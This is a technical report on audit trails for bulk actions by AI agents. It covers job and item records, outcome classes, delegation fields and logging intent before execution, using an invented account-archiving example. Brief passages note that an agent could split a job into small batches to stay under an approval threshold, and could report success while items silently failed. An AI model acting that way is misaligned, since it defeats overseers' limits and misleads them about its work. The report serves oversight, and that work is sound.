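# Audit trails for bulk actions taken by AI agents

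## What a bulk action by an AI agent is and what an audit trail must show

An audit trail is a chronological record that lets someone reconstruct what happened in a computer system and who or what caused it. Organisations have long kept audit trails for their employees and ordinary software. They now need them for AI agents too, because an agent can archive, delete, export or alter thousands of records after a single instruction. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* cites a Google Cloud survey of 3,466 senior business leaders in which more than half had deployed agents and 39% had more than ten in production. Google sells such systems, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

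### Agents, tool calls and bulk actions

An agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools and other software. It usually takes in instructions, fetches further context from other sources, processes the results, possibly acts, and returns a response, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Because agents do this with limited human supervision, Booth, Fisher and colleagues expect the scale and range of automated actions to grow steeply.

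The language model inside an agent only produces output. To change anything outside itself, it makes a tool call, which names a tool and supplies the arguments, and the surrounding software runs the tool. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other systems. Model Context Protocol (2024) gives database queries and API calls as typical uses and describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model may find and invoke them based on its own reading of the user's request. Model Context Protocol (2026), the July revision, keeps that wording and recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call. The recommendation applies to calls one at a time.

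A bulk action is one instruction or decision that changes, deletes or exports many items, however many calls it takes to carry out.

An agent can carry out a bulk action with a single call. For example, it might send a database a command to archive every account with no login for two years, and the database determines which accounts match. A log of calls would then contain one entry and no list of the affected accounts. NIST's *An Introduction to Computer Security*, a handbook that predates AI agents by decades, suggested recording the individual rows that a user read, changed or deleted, rather than only that the database program ran.

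In a batch call, the agent sends the list itself. Microsoft Graph, the interface to data in Microsoft's business software, accepts up to 20 requests in one call, according to Microsoft's *Combine multiple HTTP requests using JSON batching*. Microsoft's code libraries automatically split longer lists into batches of 20, so the developer may not know how many calls were sent. Other services accept far longer lists. A single job in Amazon's S3 storage service can act on billions of objects, according to AWS re:Post's *Querying S3 Batch Operations completion reports with Amazon Athena*.

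An agent can also repeat a single call, once for each item on a list. Such a loop is easy to miss because each call looks like an ordinary edit that a clerk makes fifty times a day, and it may not refer to the instruction that started the loop. The total does not appear anywhere unless someone adds up the calls afterwards. A size limit that checks each call separately finds only one item and allows it. Requiring a person to approve each call is no more effective, since nobody reads four thousand confirmation prompts carefully. The NIST handbook gives an older example of the problem. A personnel officer is allowed to print any record in his charge, so the only sign that he may be selling personal data is that he prints far more records than his colleagues do.

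### An invented example

This report uses one invented example, with the same numbers throughout. A company tells an agent to archive inactive customer accounts. The agent prepares a preview of 4,000 accounts, and a manager approves it. When the job runs, the target set (the exact list of items the bulk action is about to act on) contains 4,180 accounts. Each of these accounts ends in one of five outcome classes.

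| Outcome class | Accounts | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 3,971 | The system confirmed that it archived the account |
| Skipped | 42 | The account needed no change |
| Denied | 96 | A permission or policy refused the change |
| Error | 41 | The attempt broke down for some other reason |
| Unknown | 30 | No confirmed result came back |
| Total | 4,180 | |

The system reports "completed". Depending on how the company built the tool, the receiving system's logs might show this job as one call, 209 batches of 20, or 4,180 separate edits.

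### What an audit trail has to prove, and to whom

NIST's glossary entry *audit trail* describes a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct and examine the events around an operation "from inception to results". For the archiving job, the inception is the instruction and the manager's approval, and the results are 4,180 separate outcomes. NIST's *Security Audit Trail* adds that the records should support tracing in both directions. A reviewer should be able to trace the instruction to every account, and a customer service clerk handling a complaint should be able to trace that caller's account back to the instruction. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, written for computers that handle classified information, calls for enough detail to trace an action to the person or process that took it "or on whose behalf the actions were taken", a provision that matters more now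 that agents act for people.

The trail should also record attempts, because a trail that held only completed changes would omit the 96 denied accounts. The telecommunications standards body ATIS includes both attempted and completed accesses in its glossary entry *audit trail*.

Most companies that run agents already collect two other kinds of record, but neither can replace an audit trail. One is the debugging log, which helps developers find out why a program misbehaves. *Observability primer*, from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, gives "Why is this happening?" as the typical question. The reader of a debugging log is a colleague who trusts it and wants a clue to the problem. Developers can reword its messages with each release, record less detail when the log gets too long, and delete the file once they have fixed the fault.

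A performance trace follows a request through the services that handle it. It consists of spans, each of which records the start, end and status of one operation. Engineers use traces to see where time goes and how often failures occur, which takes only a representative sample of the traffic. According to OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, a sampling rate of 1% or lower quite commonly represents the rest of the traffic very accurately.

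If the agent in the archiving job works in a loop and each call has its own trace, random sampling at that 1% rate keeps about 42 of the 4,180 traces, and there is roughly a three in four chance that it misses all 30 unknown accounts. If the whole loop shares one trace, the most common sampling method keeps or drops it as a unit, so there is a 99% chance that nothing remains. Tail sampling decides after the request has finished and can keep every trace that contains an error. But archiving the wrong account produces no error, so tail sampling may well discard the trace of an action that a customer will complain about. OpenTelemetry advises against sampling where regulation prohibits dropping data, unless the unsampled data can go to cheap storage.

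The default status in a trace is also a poor fit for an audit trail. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a span starts with the status "Unset", which means that the operation finished without an error. That is a sensible default for engineers who look at millions of requests, but in an audit trail it would record an account with no confirmed result as a success unless the code explicitly marked it otherwise.

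An audit trail is read by internal auditors, regulators, courts and the customer's lawyer, who may have reason to doubt the company that kept it. This is presumably why the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets standards for the payment card industry, speaks of an "independently verifiable" trail. These readers may also need the trail years later, when the developers have left and the agent runs on a different model. The trail therefore has to last as long as someone can still raise a claim or a legal duty applies, whereas a trace is of little use once engineers have answered the performance question.

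Nobody has settled how organisations can make AI agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, or how they can tie those actions back to a human authorisation. Booth and colleagues put both questions to the public, with comments due by April 2026.

TechTarget argues that audit trails are insufficient for AI because evidence that an agent completed a step cannot prove that it should have. The article proposes a separate "decision trail" that records the evidence available, what the human reviewer actually saw, and who owned the decision. The point about evidence is right, but it probably doesn't require a second trail, because a record that runs from inception to results already has to include the preview on the manager's screen.

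### Why "completed" can hide failed items

Partial success means that some items in a bulk action reach the intended state and others do not. This is normal for large jobs, and the job's status often does not show it.

In Amazon's S3 service, the status "Complete" means that the job has tried the operation on every object in the list, though some or all of those attempts may have failed, as AWS's *Tracking job status and completion reports* explains. A job can end as "Failed" if, for example, Amazon cannot read the list or too many tasks fail. Amazon starts checking the failure rate after 1,000 tasks and stops the job only if more than half of those run so far have failed. A job of 4,180 tasks could therefore fail on 2,000 of them, evenly spread, and still end as "Complete". A job of 900 tasks could fail on all of them because it is too small for the check to begin.

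Another Amazon service, the database Timestream, uses the opposite convention. According to AWS's *Using batch load error reports*, a loading task that ran to the end with one or more errors has the status "FAILED". NGP VAN, which makes software for political campaigns, has a separate status, "CompletedWithErrors". In Salesforce's customer database, "JobComplete" means that the database has processed the job, according to *How Requests Are Processed*. A user who wants the failed records must request them separately, as described in *Get Job Failed Record Results*. An agent that works across several of these systems will collect similar status words with different meanings.

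The problem gets worse when one system passes work to another. Segment, a product that moves customer data between applications, sends records to Salesforce in batches of up to 5,000. Twilio's *How does Segment report success for Salesforce Bulk API 2.0 jobs?* explains that Segment shows "Success" as soon as Salesforce accepts the batch, even if records in it later fail because a required field is missing. Only Salesforce has the errors for each row. Agents are usually at the end of such a chain, and the status they receive may confirm only that the records were delivered.

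Ordinary scripts also tend to report completion when some of their actions have failed. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Primer* (2026) includes a script that updates user accounts in batches. It prints a warning for each account that fails, but still reports that the batch has completed and ends with a line saying the whole update is complete. An administrator at the screen can read the warnings. If an agent runs a script like this through a tool that returns only the last line, it won't see the warnings and will tell its user that everything worked.

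### A failed action and a failed control

Microsoft illustrates batching with a single call that contains five requests. The call returns a success code even though only two of the requests succeeded. One failed because its address did not support the method it used, and two failed because the caller lacked permission, including one to delete a user group.

That deletion failed because the permission control worked. A control is a measure, such as a permission, an approval or a size limit, meant to prevent, detect or correct a wrong action, and a refused action is often a sign that a control is working. If the caller had held a permission it should never have had, the group would have been deleted, the log would have shown a success, and the only failure would have been in the control. A count of failed actions would have missed that failure, and the lower count would have looked like an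 improvement.

*AS 2201*, the standard on internal control over financial reporting from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, separates design deficiencies from operating deficiencies. A control has a design deficiency if it is missing, or if it would not meet its objective even when it works as designed. It has an operating deficiency if the design is sound but the control does not operate that way, or if the person who performs it lacks the necessary authority or competence. A company that sets no upper limit on deletions has a design deficiency, and its log will never show a breach because there is no limit to breach. A company whose approver clicks "yes" without the authority to approve has an operating deficiency. Any failure of a control to work as designed is a deviation, whether or not the action succeeded.

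A control failure and a technical failure can also happen together. For example, an agent with excessive permissions tries to delete a group, and the control allows it, but the server times out. The log shows an error, and an engineer who sees only a technical fault may fix it and run the job again. A refusal does not always mean the control worked, since a permission that blocks legitimate work is also defective. Staff tend to respond to such blocks by granting the agent broader rights.

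According to PCAOB, an auditor cannot infer that a control is effective from the absence of errors in the results, and has to test the control directly. This applies well to AI agents too. A run without errors may help the auditor judge where the risk lies, but it doesn't prove that an approval step works if nobody has tried to get around it.

### What a reviewer would ask

A reviewer of the archiving job would probably start with the gap between the 4,000 accounts in the preview and the 4,180 in the target set. At least 180 targeted accounts were not in the preview, and more if some previewed accounts had since dropped out. The reviewer would want to know which accounts were added, when, and whether the manager's approval covered them. Other questions are whether anything compared the two lists before the job ran, what exactly "inactive" meant, and whether the manager or the agent chose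 that meaning.

The audit trail must also explain the outcomes. It must show which rule refused the 96 accounts and whether the agent tried them again by another route. It must show whether the 41 errors have one cause or many, whether the 30 unknown accounts are archived, and whether a second attempt on them would do harm. If the 42 skipped accounts were already archived, it must show why they were on the list. For the 3,971 successes, it must show above all how many of those customers were still active and whether the company can restore them. It must also show whether the person who received the message "completed" ever saw the other numbers.

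## What to record for each bulk action

A reviewer can answer questions like those about the archiving job only if software recorded the necessary facts at the time. The first fact to record is the action type, because later searches and failure-rate calculations group records by it.

### A catalogue of action types

An organisation that runs agents should keep a catalogue of every action type they can carry out. Each entry names the action with a verb and an object, such as archive_account or change_role, and states whether the action is reversible and how far its effects reach. These last two properties determine how much detail the log needs. The entries below, including their thresholds, are invented.

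| Action type | Can someone reverse it? | Reach | Bulk from |
|---|---|---|---|
| archive_account | Yes, if the log holds the earlier status | The customer loses access | 100 items or 1% of accounts |
| delete_file | Only while a backup or old version exists | Everyone who uses the file | 50 items |
| export_contact | No | Data leaves the company's control | 500 items |
| change_role | Yes, but not what the person did in the meantime | Every system that relies on the role | 5 items |
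| issue_refund | Rarely | The customer's bank account | 20 items or €10,000 in total |

"Tool call" is too coarse to serve as an action type. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format with seven action types for steps in an agent's operation, including tool_call, decision and error. Looking up one phone number and archiving 4,180 accounts would both be logged as tool_call, and a failure rate for tool_call would average the two. The format also requires the tool's name, which helps if each tool does one thing, but many agents have a general tool that runs any database command.

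The raw endpoint, the web address that receives the request, is too specific to identify the type of action. Contentful makes software for managing website content, and the sample log entry in its *Set up Audit Logs* has a path that includes the identifier of the individual content entry. If an agent published 4,180 entries, the log would contain 4,180 different paths. An endpoint can also be too broad, because requests to close a customer's account and to correct the spelling of their name may go to the same address. In Contentful's sample, the path ends in "published" but the activity is recorded as "Update", so a search for updates would mix publications with small corrections to drafts.

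The software that runs the agent's tool calls should assign the action type based on the tool and its arguments. If the model chose the type, it might label the same deletion "cleanup" one day and "removal" the next. A call that matches no catalogue entry should get the type "unmapped", and someone should review these calls regularly. If their share grows, a developer has probably connected a new tool without adding it to the catalogue.

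The catalogue also needs to keep retired operation names. Oracle's business software NetSuite renamed its "Delete Records" bulk operation "Void Records" in version 21.2. According to Oracle's *Viewing the Bulk Operations Summary Page and Audit Trail Records*, runs from before the upgrade keep the old name. An auditor who searches several years of records for only one of these names will therefore miss part of the history and get no warning.

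### When an action counts as bulk

The catalogue should set a threshold for the share of all records as well as the number of items, because forty supplier records are few in a large company and nearly all of them in a small one. A limit on speed helps to catch loops, since an agent can make as many edits in a minute as a clerk makes in a day. Money needs its own limit because three wrong invoices can do more harm than three thousand wrong newsletter subscriptions.

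An action should count as bulk as soon as it crosses any of these limits. The software should total the items for each instruction, and also for each agent over a period such as an hour. Otherwise an agent could archive the 4,180 accounts in 43 jobs of no more than 99 each and stay under a limit of 100. This could happen unintentionally, for example if a developer told the agent to work in small batches.

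It is safer to give every instruction a job identifier from the start and to write a record for every item, because when a loop handles its first item, nobody knows whether it will handle three or three thousand. The threshold should decide only whether the job stops for approval, not whether the log contains item records.

Exports and reads belong in the catalogue even though they change nothing. Exporting a customer list can't be undone, unlike archiving an account. Contentful's documentation lists reading, searching and exporting among the activities in its log, but the same page later says that the log does not yet support GET requests, which fetch data, because it focuses on requests that change something. An agent could apparently fetch every entry one by one without appearing in the log.

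The PostgreSQL database can have a similar gap when administrators log user activity with the pgAudit add-on. pgAudit's *Settings* groups statements into classes, and administrators choose which classes to log. A COPY command that takes data out of a table is in the READ class, so a company that logs only WRITE because it wants to track changes will have no record of an agent copying out the whole customer table.

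Agents read so often that keeping an item record for every read would make the other records hard to find. For ordinary data, a job record with the query and the number of rows is probably enough. For health records, salaries or any export, the log should list every item, since the company may later have to tell particular people that an agent disclosed their data.

### One job record and many item records

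The basic design has two levels. A job record describes the bulk action as a whole, and an item record for each target gives its outcome. All of these records carry the same job identifier, so a reader can go from either level to the other. For example, a manager who wants to know what the agent did on Monday can start from the job record, and a clerk handling a customer's complaint can start from the item record.

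When a bulk action in Contentful publishes or unpublishes entries, the system can notify other software about each one. These notices used to lack any information about what triggered them, but they now include the bulk action's identifier, according to *New contextual AppEvent and Webhook headers on content events*. The receiving software can use that identifier to link 500 notices to one job.

Red Hat's *No audit logs are captured for project deletion in production* describes a case in which one of the two levels was missing. Red Hat sells a version of Kubernetes, an open-source system for running applications on many servers. Kubernetes uses the verb "delete" when a request removes a single object and "deletecollection" when it removes a group. A large Indian bank had lost a whole project and wanted to know why. Its audit log contained several deletecollection entries, all by a system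 account that cleans up whenever someone deletes a project. The "delete" entry, which would have recorded the original instruction and the name of the user, was missing. A job identifier on the cleanup entries would at least have shown which request to look for.

### What to write at each step

Software can't fill in blanks later in an append-only log, so it writes the job record in stages, with one entry for each event and the same job identifier on every entry.

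| Event | Fields |
|---|---|
| Requested | Job identifier, time, agent and model versions, action type, the instruction or a pointer to it, the delegator |
| Target set fixed | Selection query with its values, time of the query, expected count, actual count, hash of the list, location of the stored list |
| Approved or refused | The decision, who or what made it, the count and hash that the approver saw |
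| Started | Time, tool and its version, batch size, limits in force, hash of the list about to run |
| Item outcome | Job identifier, item identifier, outcome class, previous value or a pointer to it, new value, error code, attempt number, idempotency key, time |
| Finished | Status from the receiving system, count for each outcome class, time |
| Reversed | Identifier of the reversing job and of the original job, items restored, items that nobody could restore |

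The selection query is the condition that picked the items. For the archiving job, it is the only part of the log that shows what "inactive" meant in practice. The log needs the query's values as well as its text. By default, pgAudit logs the text but not the parameters, which programs often send separately, so the log might contain "last login before $1" without the date. The software also has to store the list of selected items, because the same query can return a different list the next day.

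A hash is a short string that a program computes from some data and that changes if the data changes. Software can use hashes to compare two long lists quickly. The hash of the 4,000 accounts in the preview would differ from the hash of the 4,180 in the target set, so comparing them at the start could have stopped the job. The program must sort the identifiers and remove duplicates before computing each hash, or the same accounts in a different order will produce a different hash. Hashes don't show which accounts were added, so the log also needs both lists.

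Comparing the expected and actual counts is a cruder check than comparing the hashes, but people can read counts. A manager who would overlook two different hashes may well notice that 4,000 has become 4,180.

Reversing the job requires the previous values. If some of the archived accounts had been active and others on hold because of unpaid bills, a log with only the new status would force whoever undoes the job to guess, and setting every account back to "active" would lift the holds. For a changed field, the old value is usually short enough to store in the item record. For a deleted file, the record should point to a backup or an earlier version, which the company must keep for as long as it might want the file back. If the system allows it, the old value should come from the same transaction as the change, because a colleague could otherwise edit the account after the agent reads the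 status but before it makes the change.

The log should store the receiving system's original error code next to the outcome class. Messages written for humans change with each release and are hard to count. For refusals, the code should identify the rule that blocked the action. Sharif's draft suggests codes such as CAPABILITY_NOT_GRANTED, for an agent without the necessary permission, and SEQUENCE_VIOLATION, for a step in the wrong order. With codes like these, a reviewer could tell at once whether the 96 accounts were denied under one rule or several.

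An idempotency key is a token that stops a retry from repeating an action. The caller sends it with the request, and if the receiving system has already handled that key, it returns the earlier result and does nothing more. This matters for actions such as refunds, which, unlike archiving an account, cause harm when repeated. When the agent retries an item, the key must stay the same and the attempt number must go up. The software should build the key from the job and item identifiers. If the agent generates the keys itself and then crashes, it may plan the task again and send new keys for work it has already done. The protection works only if the receiving system supports these keys and stores them for long enough.

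If an action fails on an account and then succeeds on a retry, the log should keep both item records. The totals in the job record should count only the last outcome for each item, or they will add up to more than 4,180.

### Why intent comes before execution

Software that logs an action only after it finishes is most likely to miss the actions that went wrong. For example, if an agent sends a deletion request and its server then crashes, the files can be deleted with no log entry. If the software had logged the intended deletion first, the log would contain a request without a result, and a reviewer would know which action to check.

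A second reason, from Sharif, is that a log written after the action gives no evidence that a policy check prevented anything. The first version of his draft let software write every record afterwards. The August 2026 revision therefore adds a field for when the record was written, and requires a denial to be recorded before the action could have run. For AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the draft requires two records for any action that changes something outside the agent, one of the authorisation before the action and one of the result after it.

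Kubernetes can enforce this order. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, its server can create an audit event as soon as a request arrives, before anything acts on it. In "blocking-strict" mode, the request fails if the server can't log that first event. A fault in the logging system then stops all work on the server, which seems right for deletions and role changes but excessive for fixing a typo in a product description. The sample policy on the same page turns off these first events for all requests, so an administrator who copies it will have records of what requests did but not of when they arrived.

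*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a reusable component that builds the same idea into agent software. The component, called the "Action Audit Trail" pattern, writes one entry before each action, another after it and a separate one if the action fails. The paper's short code example fills in the session in the entry before the action but leaves it at a default value in the error entry, presumably to save space. A developer who copied the example would log errors that no query could connect to the jobs they came from.

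The stored target list names every item the job was going to touch, so a bulk action doesn't need a separate statement of intent for each one. Any account on the list without a recorded outcome must count as unknown, because the list doesn't show whether the agent sent the request for it. If the software also writes a line to the log before each batch of 20, a crash leaves at most 20 accounts in doubt for each batch in progress.

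### The archiving job as records

The final stage of the job record could look like this example, which repeats a few fields from earlier stages so that readers don't have to look them up. It leaves out the identity and approval fields and shortens the hashes.

```json
{
  "job_id": "job-7f3a",
  "event": "finished",
  "action_type": "archive_account",
  "selection_query": "last_login < '2024-09-14'",
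  "expected_count": 4000,
  "actual_count": 4180,
  "preview_hash": "41b7...",
  "target_set_hash": "9c1e...",
  "target_list": "audit-store/job-7f3a/targets",
  "outcomes": {
    "succeeded": 3971, "skipped": 42,
    "denied": 96, "error": 41, "unknown": 30
  },
  "system_status": "completed",
  "finished_at": "2026-09-14T02:11:37Z"
}
```

Two of the item records could look like this:

```json
{
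  "job_id": "job-7f3a", "item_id": "acct-20931",
  "outcome": "succeeded",
  "previous_value": {"status": "on_hold"},
  "new_value": {"status": "archived"},
  "error_code": null, "attempt": 1,
  "idempotency_key": "job-7f3a:acct-20931",
  "time": "2026-09-14T02:03:12Z"
}
{
  "job_id": "job-7f3a", "item_id": "acct-31877",
  "outcome": "unknown",
  "previous_value": {"status": "active"},
  "new_value": null,
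  "error_code": "timeout", "attempt": 2,
  "idempotency_key": "job-7f3a:acct-31877",
  "time": "2026-09-14T02:09:48Z"
}
```

The word "completed" now stands next to the five counts. The query doesn't exclude already archived accounts, which may be why 42 accounts needed no change. Account 20931 was on hold, so it must return to that status if the company reverses the job. For account 31877, the software tried twice and never got an answer. Someone should check the account before trying again, although the key makes a third attempt safe if the customer database supports it.

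### How existing systems log bulk changes

Few systems produce both levels on their own. In Amazon S3, for example, a program can delete many objects with one DeleteObjects call, and Amazon's web console uses the same call by default. For years, CloudTrail, the service that logs activity in AWS accounts, recorded the call as a single event. As AWS (2025) acknowledged on 11 June 2025, that event showed who had made the call and on which storage bucket, but not which objects it included or which of them S3 had deleted.

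CloudTrail may have omitted the object names because the list could be too large. According to a community answer on Amazon's help site, *Why is the object name missing in CloudTrail logs*, one call can list up to 1,000 objects, which could exceed CloudTrail's limit of 256 kilobytes per event. Users had to fall back on S3's server access log, which did name each object. But AWS's *How can I audit deleted or missing objects* warns that S3 delivers this log on a best-effort basis and that it may be incomplete. In the comments below that page, one user recommends the access log for auditing deletions, and another replies that nobody can treat it as an auditing tool.

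Since June 2025, CloudTrail has recorded both the overall call and one DeleteObject event per object. If an agent deleted 4,180 objects, CloudTrail would record at least five calls and 4,180 DeleteObject events. CloudTrail cannot link those calls to a single job, so the software around the agent has to create the job record.

The announcement says there will be an event for each object "included in the bulk delete request", but AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* says there is one for each object deleted. If the second wording is accurate, a refused deletion would leave no event for that object. Before relying on the change, an administrator can check this by trying to delete a file that the test account has no right to delete. According to the same page, customers can filter out the new events, so a company can have CloudTrail switched on and still lack them.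 CloudTrail also doesn't log object-level events by default, and switching this logging on after a deletion won't recover a record of it.

Contentful instead lists the items in the job record. According to its *Improved traceability in audit logs for AI Actions and Bulk Actions*, each bulk event now includes the action, such as publishing, and all affected entries and assets. When Contentful's built-in AI functions make edits, the log also records the entry, field, model and model provider. A single list is compact and easy to read, but it works less well when items have different outcomes, unless it records an outcome for each one. Contentful's description doesn't mention outcomes for individual items.

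NetSuite comes closest to the full design. Its bulk operations in subscription billing produce one audit record per run, showing the person, date, operation type and record type. A second page lists every record in the run and has a box to show only the failures. The summary count, shown as X/Y, can mislead because X includes every record that met no error, "regardless if the record was updated or not". If NetSuite treated the denied and unknown accounts as errors, the archiving job would appear as 4,013/4,180, because the 42 skipped accounts would count as processed.

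Salesforce's customer database logs bulk jobs well but doesn't log the individual items in them. Salesforce's *Bulk API 2.0 Event Type* describes an event for each change in a job's state, with the job identifier, the user, the operation, the kind of object and the numbers of records processed and failed. The event has no field for individual records, so a company has to store Salesforce's separate list of failed records with its own log of each item.

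Salesforce logs bulk jobs from its older interface separately. *Bulk API Event Type* provides counts for each batch and a yes-or-no success field, and *Bulk API Request Event Type* covers the requests that create and update jobs. Neither includes jobs from the newer interface, so an auditor who queries only one family of events may conclude that an agent did nothing in a week when it used the other interface.

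pgAudit starts from even less. It logs no statements at all until an administrator selects some classes. The number of rows that a statement affected is available through the setting log_rows, which is off by default. With the usual settings, a command that archives 4,180 accounts therefore produces the same kind of entry as a command that archives one. Switching on log_rows is an easy improvement and gives the job record its count, but it doesn't identify the rows. If the agent sends the account identifiers as a parameter, log_parameter can capture them. Administrators should then check the maximum size, because pgAudit replaces longer values with a note that it has suppressed them, and a list of 4,180 identifiers is just the kind of value that would exceed a limit.

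### What item records cost

The item records for one job take up little space, though volume is the usual objection to keeping them. In the first version of his draft, Sharif estimates that a record with optional fields takes 800 to 2,000 bytes. At 2,000 bytes each, 4,180 item records take about 8.4 megabytes, as much as a few photographs.

A company that runs a hundred such jobs a day would produce 418,000 item records a day, totaling 836 megabytes, or about 305 gigabytes a year. Sharif puts typical compression at between 5:1 and 10:1, which would reduce the year's records to between 31 and 61 gigabytes. Storing them would cost less than two dollars a month at an assumed price of three US cents per gigabyte a month. Search tools for security logs cost more and often charge by the amount of data they take in. At an assumed two dollars per uncompressed gigabyte, a year of records would cost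 about $610.

The size of each record matters more than the number of items. Storing the whole 20-kilobyte customer record as the previous value would add 8.4 gigabytes a day and raise the search tool's annual bill from about $610 to roughly $6,700. Storing only the changed field avoids nearly all of that increase. Red Hat's *New audit profiles AllRequestBodies and WriteRequestBodies generate log entries* reports the same problem in practice. With full logging switched on, a single request that listed about 30 objects added 296 kilobytes to the audit log, about 10 kilobytes per object, and the page warns that downstream security tools might not cope.

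Cloud providers also charge for the events. AWS charges €0.09869 per 100,000 data events, which include object deletions, according to its price list in euros. At that rate, the events for 4,180 deletions would cost less than half a cent, those for 100 million about €99, and those for a billion nearly €1,000, excluding storage.

The usual advice for avoiding charges of that size is bad for audit trails. Greenamyre, in *Excessive CloudTrail Charges from Bulk S3 Deletes*, notes that logging can cost more than the deletions themselves. His first remedy is to turn off data event logging temporarily before a bulk deletion, where logging is unnecessary. An administrator who does this routinely will have no item records for the company's largest deletions. His second remedy, deciding in advance which buckets need detailed logs and logging only those, is better. Anyone who does turn off logging should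 list that in the catalogue as a separate action type with a very low threshold.

AWS also offers summaries of data events at five-minute intervals. These may help someone notice a sudden burst of deletions, but they can't replace the item records when a customer asks about one file.

### Shared formats

A common format would let an auditor query several systems in the same way. None of the three formats mentioned most often has the two-level design built in.

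Contentful's log follows the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), an open scheme for describing security events. The OCSF class it uses has a fixed list of activities, including delete, export and share. Each event can name several affected resources, which suits bulk actions. But Contentful's events contain one response code for the whole request, so they can't record five different outcomes. OCSF's correlation_uid field, which links related events, could hold the job identifier.

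A fixed scheme also doesn't guarantee correct entries. OCSF's numeric event type is the class number times 100 plus the activity number, so an update in class 6001 should be 600103. Contentful's sample entry for an update has 600101, the number for a creation. This may be a mistake in the documentation, but if the real log repeats it, a query for 600101 will count updates as new content.

OpenTelemetry, the monitoring project, has conventions for generative AI that standardize the names of fields such as the model, the tool and the tool call identifier. These conventions describe spans in a performance trace, which is unsuitable as an audit trail because of sampling and the "Unset" status. They are still worth using alongside an audit trail, because if developers add the job identifier to each span, an engineer can go from a failed item to the technical details of the call.

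Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* is the only one of the three designed as an audit trail for agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and not a standard, despite its title. It expires on 19 February 2027 unless Sharif renews it. The header gives its intended status as "Standards Track", but the IETF's page for the first version lists it as an individual submission with no intended status. The IETF's rule is that Internet-Drafts should be cited only as work in progress.

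The draft has good ideas, such as the record before execution and the codes for refusals, but it doesn't suit bulk actions well. It has no field for a job identifier, although a developer could put one in the free-form action_detail field. It stores a hash of a tool's parameters and forbids the raw values, so a reviewer could check a supplied list of accounts against the hash but couldn't recover the list from the log. The developer would have to store the list separately, which the draft permits. The list would often be too long for a record anyway. With 36-character identifiers, 4,180 accounts take up about 160 kilobytes, and the draft recommends a maximum of 64 kilobytes per record.

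Its possible outcomes are success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated, so there is no value for a skipped item. "Timeout" is the closest to unknown, but some requests time out after a clear rejection, and others end without an answer for reasons other than a timeout. "Success" means that the agent had permission to proceed if the record was written before execution, and that the action worked if it was written afterwards. If software wrote both records for each of the 4,180 accounts, a query for "success" that didn't separate them would count most accounts twice and include attempts that later failed.

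A second Internet-Draft in the IETF's collection proposes that each system write its own audit records and pass the audit context to the next, so that an auditor can connect intent, delegation, authorisation and execution. Systems need to pass on a job identifier in the same way whenever an agent's work moves from one company's software to another's. Until vendors agree on how to do this, developers will have to keep their own table matching each job identifier to the identifiers that Salesforce, AWS and other vendors assign to their part of the work.

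## Recording who acted, on whose authority and with what approval

A job identifier lets a reviewer find every record of a bulk action, but it doesn't show who was responsible. Most business software records that in a single "user" field, which is enough when the person who decides on a change also logs in and makes it. But with an agent, one person may ask for the work and another may approve it, while the agent chooses the actions and logs in with an account that belongs to neither of them.

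*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organisation needs to know whose authority an agent acted on, for what task and through which chain of delegation, as well as which credential it used. The paper reviews 89 sources and concludes that few documented deployments reliably let someone trace each consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards.

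### The parties to one action

The log needs a separate field for each party. The values below are invented for the archiving job.

| Field | What it identifies | Archiving job |
|---|---|---|
| delegator | The person on whose behalf the agent acts | user-118, an analyst |
| agent | The agent that took the instruction, with its version | records-agent 3.2 |
| sub_agent | An agent that another agent started for part of the work, with its parent | crm-worker-7, started by records-agent |
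| credential | The account and token that the receiving system accepted | svc-archive, token 5d20 |
| approver | The person or rule that allowed the job to run | user-042, the manager |

The credential field should hold an identifier for the token, never the token itself, because anyone who can read the log could use the token to log in.

Account 20931, which was on hold when the agent archived it, shows how a reviewer can use the fields together. The customer database's log shows only that svc-archive changed the status at 02:03. The matching item record links that change to job-7f3a and crm-worker-7. The reviewer can then follow the parent field to records-agent, and the job record to user-118, who gave the instruction. The approval record for the same job leads to user-042. If the company had kept only the database's log, a reviewer could have traced the change only to svc-archive, which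 doesn't identify a person.

Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation can branch and merge when several agents work together, so each agent's record should point to its parent instead of filling fixed columns for a first and second agent. They also treat the organisation that configures an agent as a separate party, because it chooses the tools and supplies the credentials. A company that uses another firm's agent should record that firm too.

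Some jobs have no delegator because a schedule or an alarm starts them. The delegator field should then name the trigger and the person who set it up. If it's blank, a reviewer can't tell whether no person was involved or the software failed to record one.

The login system should supply these values wherever possible, since an agent's description of itself is weak evidence. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol recommends that a client send its name and version with every request, according to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). But the client may omit them, and it writes the name itself.

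### Shared accounts and borrowed tokens

A service account is an account for software instead of a person. Developers often let several agents share one to avoid setting up more. Suppose the archiving agent, a billing agent and a nightly script all log in as svc-archive. Nobody can tell from the database's log which of them made a change, and security staff who suspect one of them can't block it without blocking the other two. The account also needs enough permissions for all three, so the archiving agent may be able to issue refunds.

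A broad service account also creates the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own rights to do something for a person who has no right to do it. If user-118 may view customer accounts but not archive them, the database will still accept the job because it checks only svc-archive. A log that names the delegator lets an auditor discover this later. To prevent it, the company has to check the delegator's rights before the job runs.

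When an agent uses a person's token, the log is misleading because it records the agent's actions under that person's name. A manager might ask an employee to explain 4,180 edits made at two in the morning, when she was asleep. An employee who did make harmful edits could blame the agent, and the log wouldn't show which of them had made the edits. The agent also gets all of the person's permissions, however small its task.

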